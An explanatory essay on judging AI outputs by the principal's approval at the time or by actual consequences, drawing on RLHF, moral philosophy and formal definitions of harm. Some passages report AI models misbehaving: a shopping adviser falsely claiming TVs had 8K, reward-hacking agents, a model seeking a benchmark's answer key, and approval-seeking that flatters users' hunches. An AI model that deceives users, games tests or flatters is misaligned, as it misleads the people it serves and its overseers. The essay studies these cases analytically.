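# Judging AI Outputs by Approval at the Time or by Their Consequences

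## Approval at the time and results in hindsight: the two standards

An AI system's output, such as a recommendation, a translation or a piece of code, can count as acceptable because the person it serves approves of it on seeing it, or because it turns out well. The two standards usually agree. They differ when someone approves of advice that later does harm, or rejects advice that would have been right. Companies that train AI systems have to decide whether to reward approval or good results, and courts have to decide which standard to apply after something goes wrong. People faced the same choice in judging doctors and investment advisers long before AI, so much of the evidence comes from philosophy, psychology and law.

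The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. Under the *approval-time standard*, an output is acceptable if the principal approves of it when the system produces it, given what they know then. Under the *outcome standard*, an output is acceptable if its actual consequences, judged afterwards, are good enough. The standards differ on who judges the output, when, and with what information.

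Under the approval-time standard, only the principal's judgment counts. Under the outcome standard, the judge may be the principal, an auditor or a court, but their job is to establish what happened, and their consent is irrelevant. The *overseer* is whoever rates the system's outputs. In practice this is sometimes the principal, but more often a hired rater or another model.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, a study of how people rate other people's decisions, Baron and Hershey (1988) distinguished what only the decision maker knew at the time, what only the later judge knows, and what both know. In the cases they studied, the judge knows the outcome and the decision maker did not. An AI adviser adds a second information gap, between the system and the principal. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. The chatbot could see a full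 table of product features and the shopper could not. Most of what the shopper knew about the products therefore came from the output being judged, and approval in that position is reliable only to the extent that the chatbot is honest.

The outcome standard also needs a date on which to judge, because consequences, unlike approval, continue to emerge over time. An investment that looks good after a month may look terrible after a year.

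These answers can also be combined in other ways. For example, a shop can ask customers for a rating after the parcel has arrived, which gives it the principal's opinion informed by results. Liang and colleagues distinguish *foresight feedback*, based on the rater's prediction of what will happen, from *hindsight feedback*, which the rater gives after seeing real or simulated consequences.

### The four cases

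The principal can approve or reject an output, and the result can be good or harmful, which gives four cases. In the ordinary case, the principal approves and the result is good. For example, an assistant drafts a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit, the tenant likes it and sends it, and the money arrives. An approved output can also be harmful, as when a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution. One of the models that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings generated a claim that two of the three sets on offer had it, when none did. A shopper who believes the claim rates the advice highly, buys a set, and discovers at home that it doesn't have 8K resolution.

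People can also reject an output that is wrong. For example, a translation tool turns "contains nuts" into "contains no nuts", and the restaurant owner, who reads both languages, deletes the line. Or they can reject an output that is right, as when an assistant correctly warns a bookkeeper that a spreadsheet counts March twice, but the bookkeeper is sure it doesn't and the wrong total goes into the accounts.

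Rejected outputs are harder to study because advice that nobody follows has few consequences of its own. To place it in the grid, someone has to work out what would have happened if the user had followed it, which takes a minute for the spreadsheet but may be impossible for advice to leave a job.

Statisticians and poker players use a similar grid, but with the quality of the decision in place of approval. Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column for members of the American Statistical Association, calls a good decision that ends badly a "bad beat" and a bad decision that ends well "dumb luck". It treats dumb luck as the dangerous case because people learn to repeat the mistake. In the approval grid, the shopper with the wrong television and an investor who lost money on a sound bet both belong under approved and harmful, even though the shopper was given false information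 and the investor was unlucky.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant advises a principal who has three choices. Option A has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 40. Option C is a certain gain of 5. The principal can also do nothing and stay at 0. The figures stand for value to the principal, with any dislike of risk already counted, and the assistant states the odds correctly. The expected value of A, meaning the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities, is

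0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5.

The assistant recommends A, the principal approves, and the loss occurs.

The recommendation was acceptable under the approval-time standard, which counts only the principal's view beforehand, so the later loss doesn't change that verdict. It was unacceptable under the outcome standard because C would have left the principal 45 better off, and doing nothing would have left them 40 better off.

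Neither verdict depends on the expected value of 7.5. Expected value is a third standard, which measures how good the bet was given the odds. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Edwards, who wrote in 1984 that the evaluation of a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". By that test, A was the better recommendation, and it would be better than C at any chance of loss below 10%. Philosophers would say that A was right relative to the evidence and C right relative to the facts.

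Approval matches expected value when a sensible principal hears and understands the correct odds, because the principal will then choose the better bet. The two can differ if the principal misunderstands the odds or the assistant misstates them. Changing the details of the example shows how much the three measures can differ.

| What happens | Expected value of A | Approval-time standard | Outcome standard | Better bet |
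|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal takes A and loses 40 | 7.5 | acceptable | unacceptable | A |
| Principal takes A and gains 10 | 7.5 | acceptable | acceptable | A |
| Assistant gives a 15% risk as 5%; principal takes A and gains 10 | 2.5 | acceptable | acceptable | C |
| Principal refuses A and takes C; A would have gained 10 | 7.5 | unacceptable | acceptable, going by what A would have brought | A |

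The case of the misstated risk is the most worrying. The principal is happy and the money arrives, as it will 85 times in 100, but the advice was still worse than C. Advice can therefore meet both standards without being sound.

The main problem with using expected value for everything is that nobody can observe it. The example has true probabilities only because it stipulates them. A real assistant's "95%" is an estimate, and checking it takes either a better-informed judge or a long record of results.

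### Three uses of a standard

People use standards of acceptability to define acceptable behaviour, provide a training signal, and assign blame. Much confusion comes from assuming that one standard must serve all three purposes.

A definition settles which outputs are acceptable, whether or not anyone can tell at the time. In discussing consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a procedure for making decisions. The criterion of a good stock investment is its total return, but the best procedure for choosing one may be to buy an index fund. In the same way, a company could hold that good consequences make advice acceptable and still train its assistant on approval, if training on consequences produced worse advice. Whether a definition is correct and whether the matching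 training signal works well are therefore separate questions.

Whether an act was wrong is also a separate question from whether the person who did it deserves blame. In the encyclopedia's example, Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, who dies when the bus crashes in a freak accident. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly, since the actual consequences were terrible, but call it "blameless wrongdoing" because she meant well and could not have foreseen the crash. The assistant that recommended A is in much the same position, except that the 5% risk was foreseeable and the principal accepted it.

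Outcomes can still matter to blame. Baron and Hershey, who think outcomes have no direct bearing on the quality of a decision, allow that it generally makes sense to punish worse consequences more severely, because it is usually hard to find out what the decision maker knew and the severity of the harm is a clue to negligence. In the worked example, suppose an investigator has no record of what the assistant knew, and thinks it equally likely that the true risk of A was 5% or 15%. After a loss, the probability that it was 15% rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75%. After a gain, it falls only to about 47%. If a complete record shows that the risk really was 5%, and that the assistant said so, the investigator learns nothing more about the advice from the loss.

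The requirement for a training signal is looser than for either of these, because the signal can be wrong about a single output as long as it is right on average. One loss on A would wrongly push a model towards recommending C, but over 100 independent recommendations, A should bring in about 750 and C exactly 500. The results of A vary so much that it takes roughly 76 of them before the gap between 7.5 and 5 is twice the standard error of the average. So the outcome standard is a poor way to judge one recommendation, but it could still be a decent training signal if someone can collect enough results soon enough to use them.

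Approval could teach the same lesson without waiting for results if overseers weighed the odds properly. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a proposal for systems that take whatever action they expect their overseer to rate highest, advises giving the top rating to the action that was the best choice before the outcome was known. But the overseer's understanding limits this approach. The proposal concedes that in chess, such a system plays the moves that the overseer thinks are good, which may not actually be good.

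### How a standard becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The training method then adjusts the program so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds it settles on heating the room when the room is cold. Because heating now affects the temperature later, the goal is to maximize a sum over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The method doesn't specify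 the source of the reward, which could be a thermometer reading, a bank balance or somebody's opinion.

No instrument measures the quality of a conversational answer, so *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses people's opinions. In the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, developers first train a language model on example answers until it responds to questions instead of just continuing text. People then compare answers to the same prompt, and the developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like a given answer. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. As Lambert explains, an episode usually consists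 of one prompt and one answer. Nothing that happens after the answer affects the score. RLHF therefore applies the approval-time standard indirectly, because the raters are often not the principal and the reward model only predicts the raters' judgments. Developers now also train models on automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. These checks depend less on opinion, but they also don't measure what happens when somebody uses the answer.

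Any such score can miss part of what the designer wanted, and a model trained on it will learn to exploit the gap. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. NIST, the US standards agency, describes "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts two early cases that DeepMind researchers had collected. In a boat-racing game, the program drove in circles picking up power-ups and never finished the race. In another task, a digital claw was supposed to grab a ball but hovered in front of it, which fooled the human observer. One program exploited a point count and the other exploited a person's approval, so switching from one kind of signal to the other does not by itself solve the problem. Reward hacking also persists in more capable models. Rogero cites Anthropic's finding,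 from March 2026, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key, succeeding in two of the eighteen attempts that Anthropic documented.

Often the unintended behaviour is merely odd. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how several of the company's models picked up a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward scored answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. Developers had applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, but during training goblin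 mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that setting.

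## Arguments from cases: right on the facts or right on the evidence

Moral philosophers have argued for more than a century over whether an act is wrong because of what it actually does or because of what the agent had reason to expect. Derek Parfit answered in *On What Matters* (2011) that "wrong" has a separate sense for each. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes his definitions. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense when it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense when it would be wrong if the agent believed what the evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. "Right" has the same three senses.

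In the magazine's example, someone takes a sweet from a baby for fun, not knowing that it is poisoned. This saves the baby's life, so the act is right relative to the facts but wrong relative to the thief's beliefs. Evidence and belief can also differ. If the wrapper is labelled "poisonous to infants" and a kind person reads the label without realizing that the sweet would harm the baby, then letting the baby keep it is right relative to that person's beliefs but wrong relative to their evidence.

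### A sensible choice that is certain not to be best

The best-known case in this debate comes from Frank Jackson. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) quotes his 1991 description in full. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will relieve it without curing it. Of two other drugs, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which. Michael Zimmerman later put numbers on a version of the case, and *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011) reproduces his version.

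| Option | Value if A is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B (partial relief) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drug B has the highest expected value. But Jill knows before she chooses that it isn't the best drug for John, because one of the others, though she doesn't know which, is the cure and would score 50. By contrast, in the earlier example of a bet with a 95% chance of gaining 10, the recommended option would usually have been the best one on the facts too.

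Better evidence wouldn't necessarily change her choice. If p is the probability that A is the cure, A has the higher expected value only when 50p − 100(1 − p) is more than 40, so p must exceed 14/15, or about 93%. A doctor who was 90% sure A was the cure should still prescribe B.

The miners case has the same structure. Parfit took it from Donald Regan, and *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) made it central to a debate about logic. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, the water is rising, and the rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in. They have enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, and blocking the wrong one drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts half fill and only the lowest miner drowns. At even odds, blocking a shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine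 for certain, so the rescuers should block neither, even though they know that blocking one of the shafts would save everyone.

G. E. Moore's older defence of the fact-based view allows people to act on what is *probably* best. As Kolodny and MacFarlane point out, that doesn't help here, since the rescuers are certain that blocking neither shaft isn't best. Acting on what is probably best can also be a mistake in ordinary life. At a blind country junction there is probably no car coming, so speeding through is probably best on the facts, but nobody should do it. Kolodny and MacFarlane credit Allan Gibbard with the explanation, which is that a ranking of outcomes from best to worst leaves out how bad the worst is. If the danger were a mud puddle instead of a collision, the odds and the ranking would be the same, but speeding through might be fine.

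The logical puzzle comes from two statements that most people accept: if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block a shaft. Kolodny and MacFarlane avoid this conclusion by denying that *modus ponens*, the rule that lets one infer Q from P and "if P then Q", always holds. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) also treats the rule as invalid, while other philosophers have tried to solve the puzzle and keep the rule.

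### The dispute between Zimmerman and Graham

Almost everyone in this debate thinks that a conscientious Jill would prescribe drug B, but they disagree about whether prescribing it would be morally wrong. W. D. Ross switched sides, according to Zimmerman's *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, proposing the fact-based view in *The Right and the Good* and repudiating it in *Foundations of Ethics*.

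Zimmerman defends the evidence-based view, on which people ought to choose the option with the greatest expected value given their evidence. Smith reconstructs his argument from the drug case. When a conscientious person asks "What ought I to do?", she is asking about her moral obligation, and she will never deliberately do what she believes is wrong overall. A conscientious Jill would prescribe B. But on the fact-based view, B is certain to be wrong, and Jill can work that out, so Zimmerman concludes that the fact-based view must be mistaken.

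Smith thinks this argument fails. Suppose Jill has studied moral philosophy and is 99.98% sure that the fact-based view is true. She should still prescribe B, since the other drugs are far too dangerous, and Zimmerman accepts that a conscientious person may run a risk of acting wrongly. The same holds at 99.998%. The argument works only if she should choose differently at 100%, and it is hard to see why she should.

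Smith's other objection is that Zimmerman's argument also counts against his own view. Harry is a doctor whose patient has a tremor. The worst possible result is −30 if he does nothing, −110 under one treatment and −160 under the other, and Harry has no idea of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks that a conscientious Harry would still do nothing, to avoid the risk that his patient loses the use of a hand. If so, he deliberately does what is wrong on the evidence-based view, and by Zimmerman's reasoning that view should also be rejected, in favour of a rule that minimizes the worst possible loss. Some further case would then refute that rule in the same way. Zimmerman replies that Harry ought to do whatever has the greatest expected value, whether or not he can find out what it is. But a defender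 of the fact-based view could similarly say that Jill ought to do whatever is in fact best, whether or not she can find out what it is.

Peter Graham, the most active of those defenders, describes a case in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* in which Chen flips a light switch to help a friend look for a wallet. Chen cannot know that the switch is wired to a bomb, which kills twenty people. Many readers feel that Chen did nothing wrong, but Graham counts this as blameless wrongdoing, like taking the wrong coat from a cloakroom because it looks exactly like one's own. He even accepts that Chen would have deserved blame for *not* flipping the switch, since as far as she knew she would have been refusing a friend an easy favour.

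In his reply on the drug case, Graham rejects Zimmerman's claim that conscientious people never knowingly do wrong. According to Smith's *Moral Decision Guides* (2022), Graham holds that some wrongs are more serious than others. Leaving John partly cured is a small wrong and killing him is a grave one, so a conscientious doctor accepts the small wrong to avoid risking the grave one. When people say that Jill "ought" to prescribe B, the partial cure, he thinks they mean that it is the rational way to pursue her goals. In the same sense, a devil ought to cause a plague rather than an earthquake if the plague would bring more suffering. Smith answers that Jill morally ought to prescribe B even if she doesn't care about morality. Graham later tied the "ought" to the goals that Jill should ideally have, but Smith argues that those goals are moral ones, so the "ought" is still a moral one.

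Smith uses the facts to determine whether an act is right, but adds a set of decision guides for people who don't know all the facts. In her view, blame depends partly on whether the person did what they believed the guides recommended. This approach seems the most useful for judging AI outputs because it lets a company say that its assistant gave the advice it should have given, even though that advice was not the best.

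### Advice from someone who knows more

The evidence-based view has difficulty explaining advice from someone better informed. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine a rescuer who concludes that she ought to leave both shafts open. An adviser who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If "ought" meant "best given the rescuer's evidence", her conclusion would be correct and the adviser would knowingly be saying something false. Giving the two speakers different senses of "ought" doesn't help, because then they wouldn't be disagreeing, just as someone in Miami who says it is warm here doesn't disagree with someone in Anchorage who says it isn't. The "no" sounds like real disagreement, which suggests that both are asking what is best on the facts.

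A variant of the case counts against that conclusion. The adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better than the rescuer does. He can tell that leaving both shafts open will either save everyone or drown everyone, while blocking shaft A guarantees nine survivors. He would naturally say, "No, you ought to block shaft A." But blocking A is certain not to be best on the facts, and it isn't best on the rescuer's evidence either. In *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a similar point against Graham, who had used advice to argue for the fact-based view, by noting that partly informed advisers say "ought" as naturally as fully informed ones.

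Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, offers a way to keep the evidence-based view. What someone ought to do depends on the evidence available to them when they act, which may be better than what they have when they first ask. The adviser who says "block shaft A" therefore says something true, because the rescuer will have his information by the time she picks up a sandbag. If he is out of earshot, she ought to leave both shafts open. It is slightly odd that an "ought" depends on whether a message arrives, but the result matches what most people would want the rescuer to do.

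Zimmerman's answers have changed. *What Kind of Perspectivism?* (Kiesewetter 2018) reports that he first held that a better-informed adviser's statement could be morally justified without being true, which makes good advice look like a justified lie. He later proposed that Jill is asking what she would be obliged to do if she and her adviser both behaved as they should until then. Kiesewetter objects with a case in which Jill's colleague Jack knows which drug is the cure but just shrugs. If Jack had behaved properly, Jill would have prescribed the cure, so on this reading drug B is certainly the wrong answer to her question, even though it is clearly what she should prescribe.

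### Moral luck

People often blame agents differently when their results differ, even if they had the same evidence and acted the same way. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this puzzle famous as *moral luck* in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel compared two drunk drivers who swerve onto the pavement, one who meets nobody and one who kills a pedestrian. Most people blame the second driver far more, yet they also believe that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control. Nagel didn't think this conflict was easy to resolve, because luck also affects a person's character and the situations they face, and setting aside everything due to luck leaves very little to judge.

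As noted earlier, severe harm is a clue to carelessness, which explains part of this habit. It can't explain blaming one of Nagel's two drivers more than the other, because they are assumed to be equally careless. If they do deserve different amounts of blame, then results themselves affect how much blame someone deserves.

Williams wrote about a painter, loosely modelled on Gauguin, who abandons his family to work in Tahiti. Whether he can justify this to himself depends on whether he becomes a great artist, which he can't know when he leaves. But Williams didn't count every failure against him. Discovering that he had no talent would show that the project was a mistake, while an injury on the way would end it without showing this. The same test is useful for AI advice. Suppose an assistant recommends a supplier as financially sound and the supplier fails to deliver. If the company was already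 insolvent, the assistant was wrong about its finances. If a flood destroyed a healthy company's warehouse, the failure to deliver shows very little about the recommendation.

### What the cases can settle

Arithmetic alone shows that the best choice on the evidence can be certain not to be the best on the facts, and this holds for a wide range of values and probabilities. Nearly everyone also agrees about what Jill should do. That agreement matters to anyone designing an adviser, because even Graham wouldn't want one that gambled on drug A.

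Intuitions do much less to settle which view of wrongness is correct. Mason supports the evidence-based view but says that the drug case alone is no argument for it. She notes that Fred Feldman considered a case with the same structure and still concluded that the right act is the one that is actually best. Chen's light switch case leaves the question open in the same way. Philip Fox defends another common argument, that morality has to guide action and the fact-based view can't. Mason and Graham both reply that supporters of this argument seldom make clear what guidance is or whom morality should guide. An instruction to maximize expected value, for example, doesn't help someone who can't calculate it.

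The cases also apply less widely than they seem to. They need an option that falls between the best and the worst, and Kiesewetter points out that some moral theories don't allow for one. A theory that judges acts only by whether they conform to a rule has no middle option. A company that forbids its assistant to deceive users under any circumstances can't defend a small deception as the equivalent of drug B.

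Chappell suspects that the two sides barely disagree. A conscientious person ultimately cares about how well things actually go, and decides by looking at the prospects given the evidence. Mason similarly observes that people use "right" for different purposes. Jill may say that drug A would have been the right choice when she wants to learn from the case, while John may say that she did the right thing when he is judging her as a doctor. This is a good reason to use different standards for different purposes. But cases can't show how often the standards conflict in practice, because whoever writes a case sets the odds. Experiments on outcome bias also suggest that readers may judge a case differently because they know how it ends.

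### Whose evidence counts for an AI output

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, apply the distinction directly to AI. They describe a formal logic that separates the two kinds of obligation, as part of research toward testing the ethical behaviour of AI systems with theorem provers. Anyone who uses such a logic has to specify what the agent knows, which is difficult with an AI adviser because the system and the principal may have different evidence.

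A system can be right to give advice that its principal should not follow. Suppose an assistant has read trial data that Jill hasn't seen, and the data show that A is the cure. On its evidence, the assistant should recommend A. On Kiesewetter's account, whether Jill should follow the recommendation depends on whether she has good reason to distrust it. If she doesn't, she ought to prescribe A, because otherwise she would be ignoring evidence available to her. If she does, perhaps because the assistant has invented drug trials before, she ought to prescribe B, even though the assistant is correct this time.

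The assistant could also tell Jill to prescribe B without sharing the trial data. Kiesewetter discusses a bystander who does this, and concludes that the statement is literally true, since Jill ought to prescribe B while she remains ignorant. Its fault is the false suggestion that it draws on the best information the speaker could share. Jill would probably approve of the advice, and a reviewer who looked only at her evidence would pass it, so the reviewer needs to look at the assistant's evidence too.

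The positions are reversed when the principal knows more than the AI. Suppose a user who moved abroad in March asks a tax assistant which allowance to claim and doesn't mention the move. The answer may be right on the assistant's evidence, but the user knows about the move and should still reject it. Kiesewetter's 2018 version of his view, however, counts the evidence that agents would have when they act if they had first done everything they had decisive reason to do. If one obvious question would have revealed the move, not knowing about it doesn't excuse the assistant's answer.

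It is less clear what a language model's evidence includes. The conversation and any documents it has open surely count. It is harder to say whether a fact counts if the model can recall it under one wording of a question but not another. Mason's test is based on what a reasonable agent would believe in the circumstances, so it can be applied without looking inside the model. Someone then has to decide how competent a reasonable AI system is, much as courts decide what to expect of a reasonable person in negligence cases.

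Approval differs from evidence-relative rightness because a principal can approve against the evidence. In the table below, John is the principal, the evidence gives A and C even odds of being the cure, and A is in fact the cure. A "hunch" is a firm belief without support.

| Output | Right on the facts? | Right on the evidence? | Right on John's beliefs? | Does John approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
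| Recommends B; John accepts the odds | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Recommends A, to match John's hunch about A | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Recommends C, to match John's hunch about C | no | no | yes | yes |
| Recommends B; John has a hunch about A | no | yes | no | no |

John's approval follows his beliefs in every row, so an assistant that aims for approval will do well by agreeing with his hunches. His approval can also depart from his beliefs, for instance if he accepts the odds but says yes to A because the assistant describes the complete cure so appealingly. He might defend that choice by saying that he minds death less than the figures imply. But for A to be the better bet at even odds, he would have to rate death above 30, which is not far below partial relief.

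In the drug case, what the model learns also depends on how the developer turns outcomes into a training signal. Suppose a model earns one point when it recommends the drug that turned out best, and nothing otherwise. Recommending A or C earns half a point on average and recommending B never earns anything, so training would teach the model to risk patients' lives. If the reward is instead the value of the result, A and C average −25, B earns 40, and the model learns to recommend B. Even then, someone has to choose what to compare a result with before calling it good or bad, because partial relief is 40 better than no treatment but 10 worse than the cure.

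## What an outcome is compared with, and when it is measured

Applying the outcome standard requires choosing a *baseline*, the alternative course of events to compare the outcome with, and a *judgment date*, when the outcome is assessed. In the earlier worked example, the loss on option A was worse than both doing nothing and taking option C, the certain gain of 5. But if the assistant had advised doing nothing, the result would have been 5 worse than C and no worse than doing nothing, so the verdict would depend on the baseline.

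### A formula for harm

The predominant definition of harm in philosophy is the *counterfactual comparative account*. An action harms someone if they would have been better off overall had the agent not done it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They replace "had not done it" with a default action ā, which whoever asks the question has to specify. For a new drug it might be a placebo, and for alleged medical negligence it might be standard clinical practice. If the agent takes action a in situation x and outcome y follows, the harm is

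h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action could have produced. P is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened, and U is its value to the user. The "max" sets the harm to zero wherever the default would have been no better. Averaging h over the possible outcomes of action a gives the expected harm before anyone acts, and reversing the subtraction gives the expected benefit. The figures for option A are as follows.

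| Default action | Harm if the loss occurs | Expected harm of A | Expected benefit of A | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Take C | 45 | 0.05 × 45 = 2.25 | 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 | 2.5 |
| Take A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Richens and colleagues prove that the last column equals the difference in expected value between the action and the default. So harm adds nothing to expected value unless someone cares more about causing losses than about missing gains, as doctors often do. Suppose half the patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is the same, but half of the people killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero.

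To build in this preference, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures aversion to causing harm. The choice of default then affects what the assistant should recommend. With λ = 1.2 and doing nothing as the default, A scores 7.5 − 2.4 = 5.1, which is more than C's score of 5. With C as the default, A scores 7.5 − 2.7 = 4.8, which is less than C's.

They also prove a theorem about any reward that depends only on the situation, the action and what followed, whether it is based on outcomes or learned from human feedback. If the user cares enough about outcomes, the probabilities of those outcomes can change in a way that makes the best-scoring policy needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would do at least as well on average with less expected harm. Retraining on the new outcomes doesn't fix this. The theorem doesn't show how common such changes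 are, but one of their examples makes the problem look fairly ordinary. An assistant that manages Alice's investment can scale it up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. If its objective penalizes variance, it never makes that trade and may cancel the investment instead, because the variance includes market swings that the assistant didn't cause.

### Pre-emption and omission

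The comparative account has trouble when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. In a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Omissions cause the opposite problem. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, when Batman only failed to benefit him.

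Richens and colleagues handle omissions by comparing what someone does with a default action. If nobody owes Robin any clubs, the default is not to give them, so keeping them does no harm. If Robin had paid for them in a shop, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him. For pre-emption, they use a second formula that counts only some of the routes from action to outcome, and whoever applies it has to decide which routes to leave out. When Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, the formula leaves out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, so the theft counts as harming Bob.

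Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility*, a level of well-being that the person could expect, in place of a default action. On their definition an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The test for causation changes the action while holding some other facts as they were. The cannonball did not actually kill Batman. If that fact is held fixed and the heart attack is removed, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The golf clubs case does not meet the first condition for harm, because Robin had no reason to expect them. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where tips are normal, but not in much of Europe.

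In one case from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over and the crash is 8 seconds away, so the car steers into a fence and injures him slightly. Doing nothing would have injured him badly. If the manufacturer allowed the system only those two options, the system harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If that counts as a third option, the same injury is strict harm. The dispute is about which alternatives count, and they don't claim to settle it.

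Each group has a good objection to the other. Beckers and colleagues point out that under Richens and colleagues' formula, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm, as in the last row of the table above. Yet a doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction has surely harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that someone asking what the drug did should choose "no treatment" as the default, even though prescribing it was normal practice. Their objection to the causal test is the case of an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, but the causal test lets the analyst hold fixed that the first sniper never fired. A rescue would then have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier,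 which seems wrong.

The formula from Richens and colleagues looks more useful for training because it gives a number and works with many possible actions. The causal definition is better suited to explaining a single incident, although the officer case shows that using it can lead to blaming too many people. Both require the user to choose a default.

### More than two options

Choosing a baseline is harder when there are several alternatives. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes a hypothetical choice between three ways of handling tuberculosis, with outcomes scored from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

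| Option | Results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

No trial can show how one patient would have done under two treatments, so the data give only upper and lower limits on the share who benefit. In this case, the limits show that strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half of patients, weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half, and going untreated is better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. A hospital that switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many people as it harmed would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though most patients would do better untreated than on weak antibiotics.

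Sawant and Stensrud conclude that people should compare expected utilities, which can't lead in a circle. Their example counts patients and ignores how much each gains or loses, whereas Richens and colleagues weigh each loss by its size. The circle also depends on changing the baseline at each step. If the hospital had compared every option with no treatment, it would have noticed the problem. An AI company that compares each new model only with the previous one could make the same mistake.

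### The baselines that AI researchers choose

Recent AI papers use different baselines, depending on the system's job. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that narrows down an expert's options. It compares the result with the expert's unaided prediction, so the software can do harm only where the expert would have been right alone. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) compares releasing an answer with abstaining. A guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a harmful event by more than a set amount, and the designers decide what counts as harmful. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action with one that does worse on average, and measures the share of people who would have done better under the second.

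Definitions of harm written for incident databases often do not specify a baseline for comparison. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a risk assessment framework, defines AI harm as damage to people, organizations, society or the environment from the use or misuse of AI. This definition is convenient for collecting reports, but it does not specify whether damage counts if it would have happened without AI.

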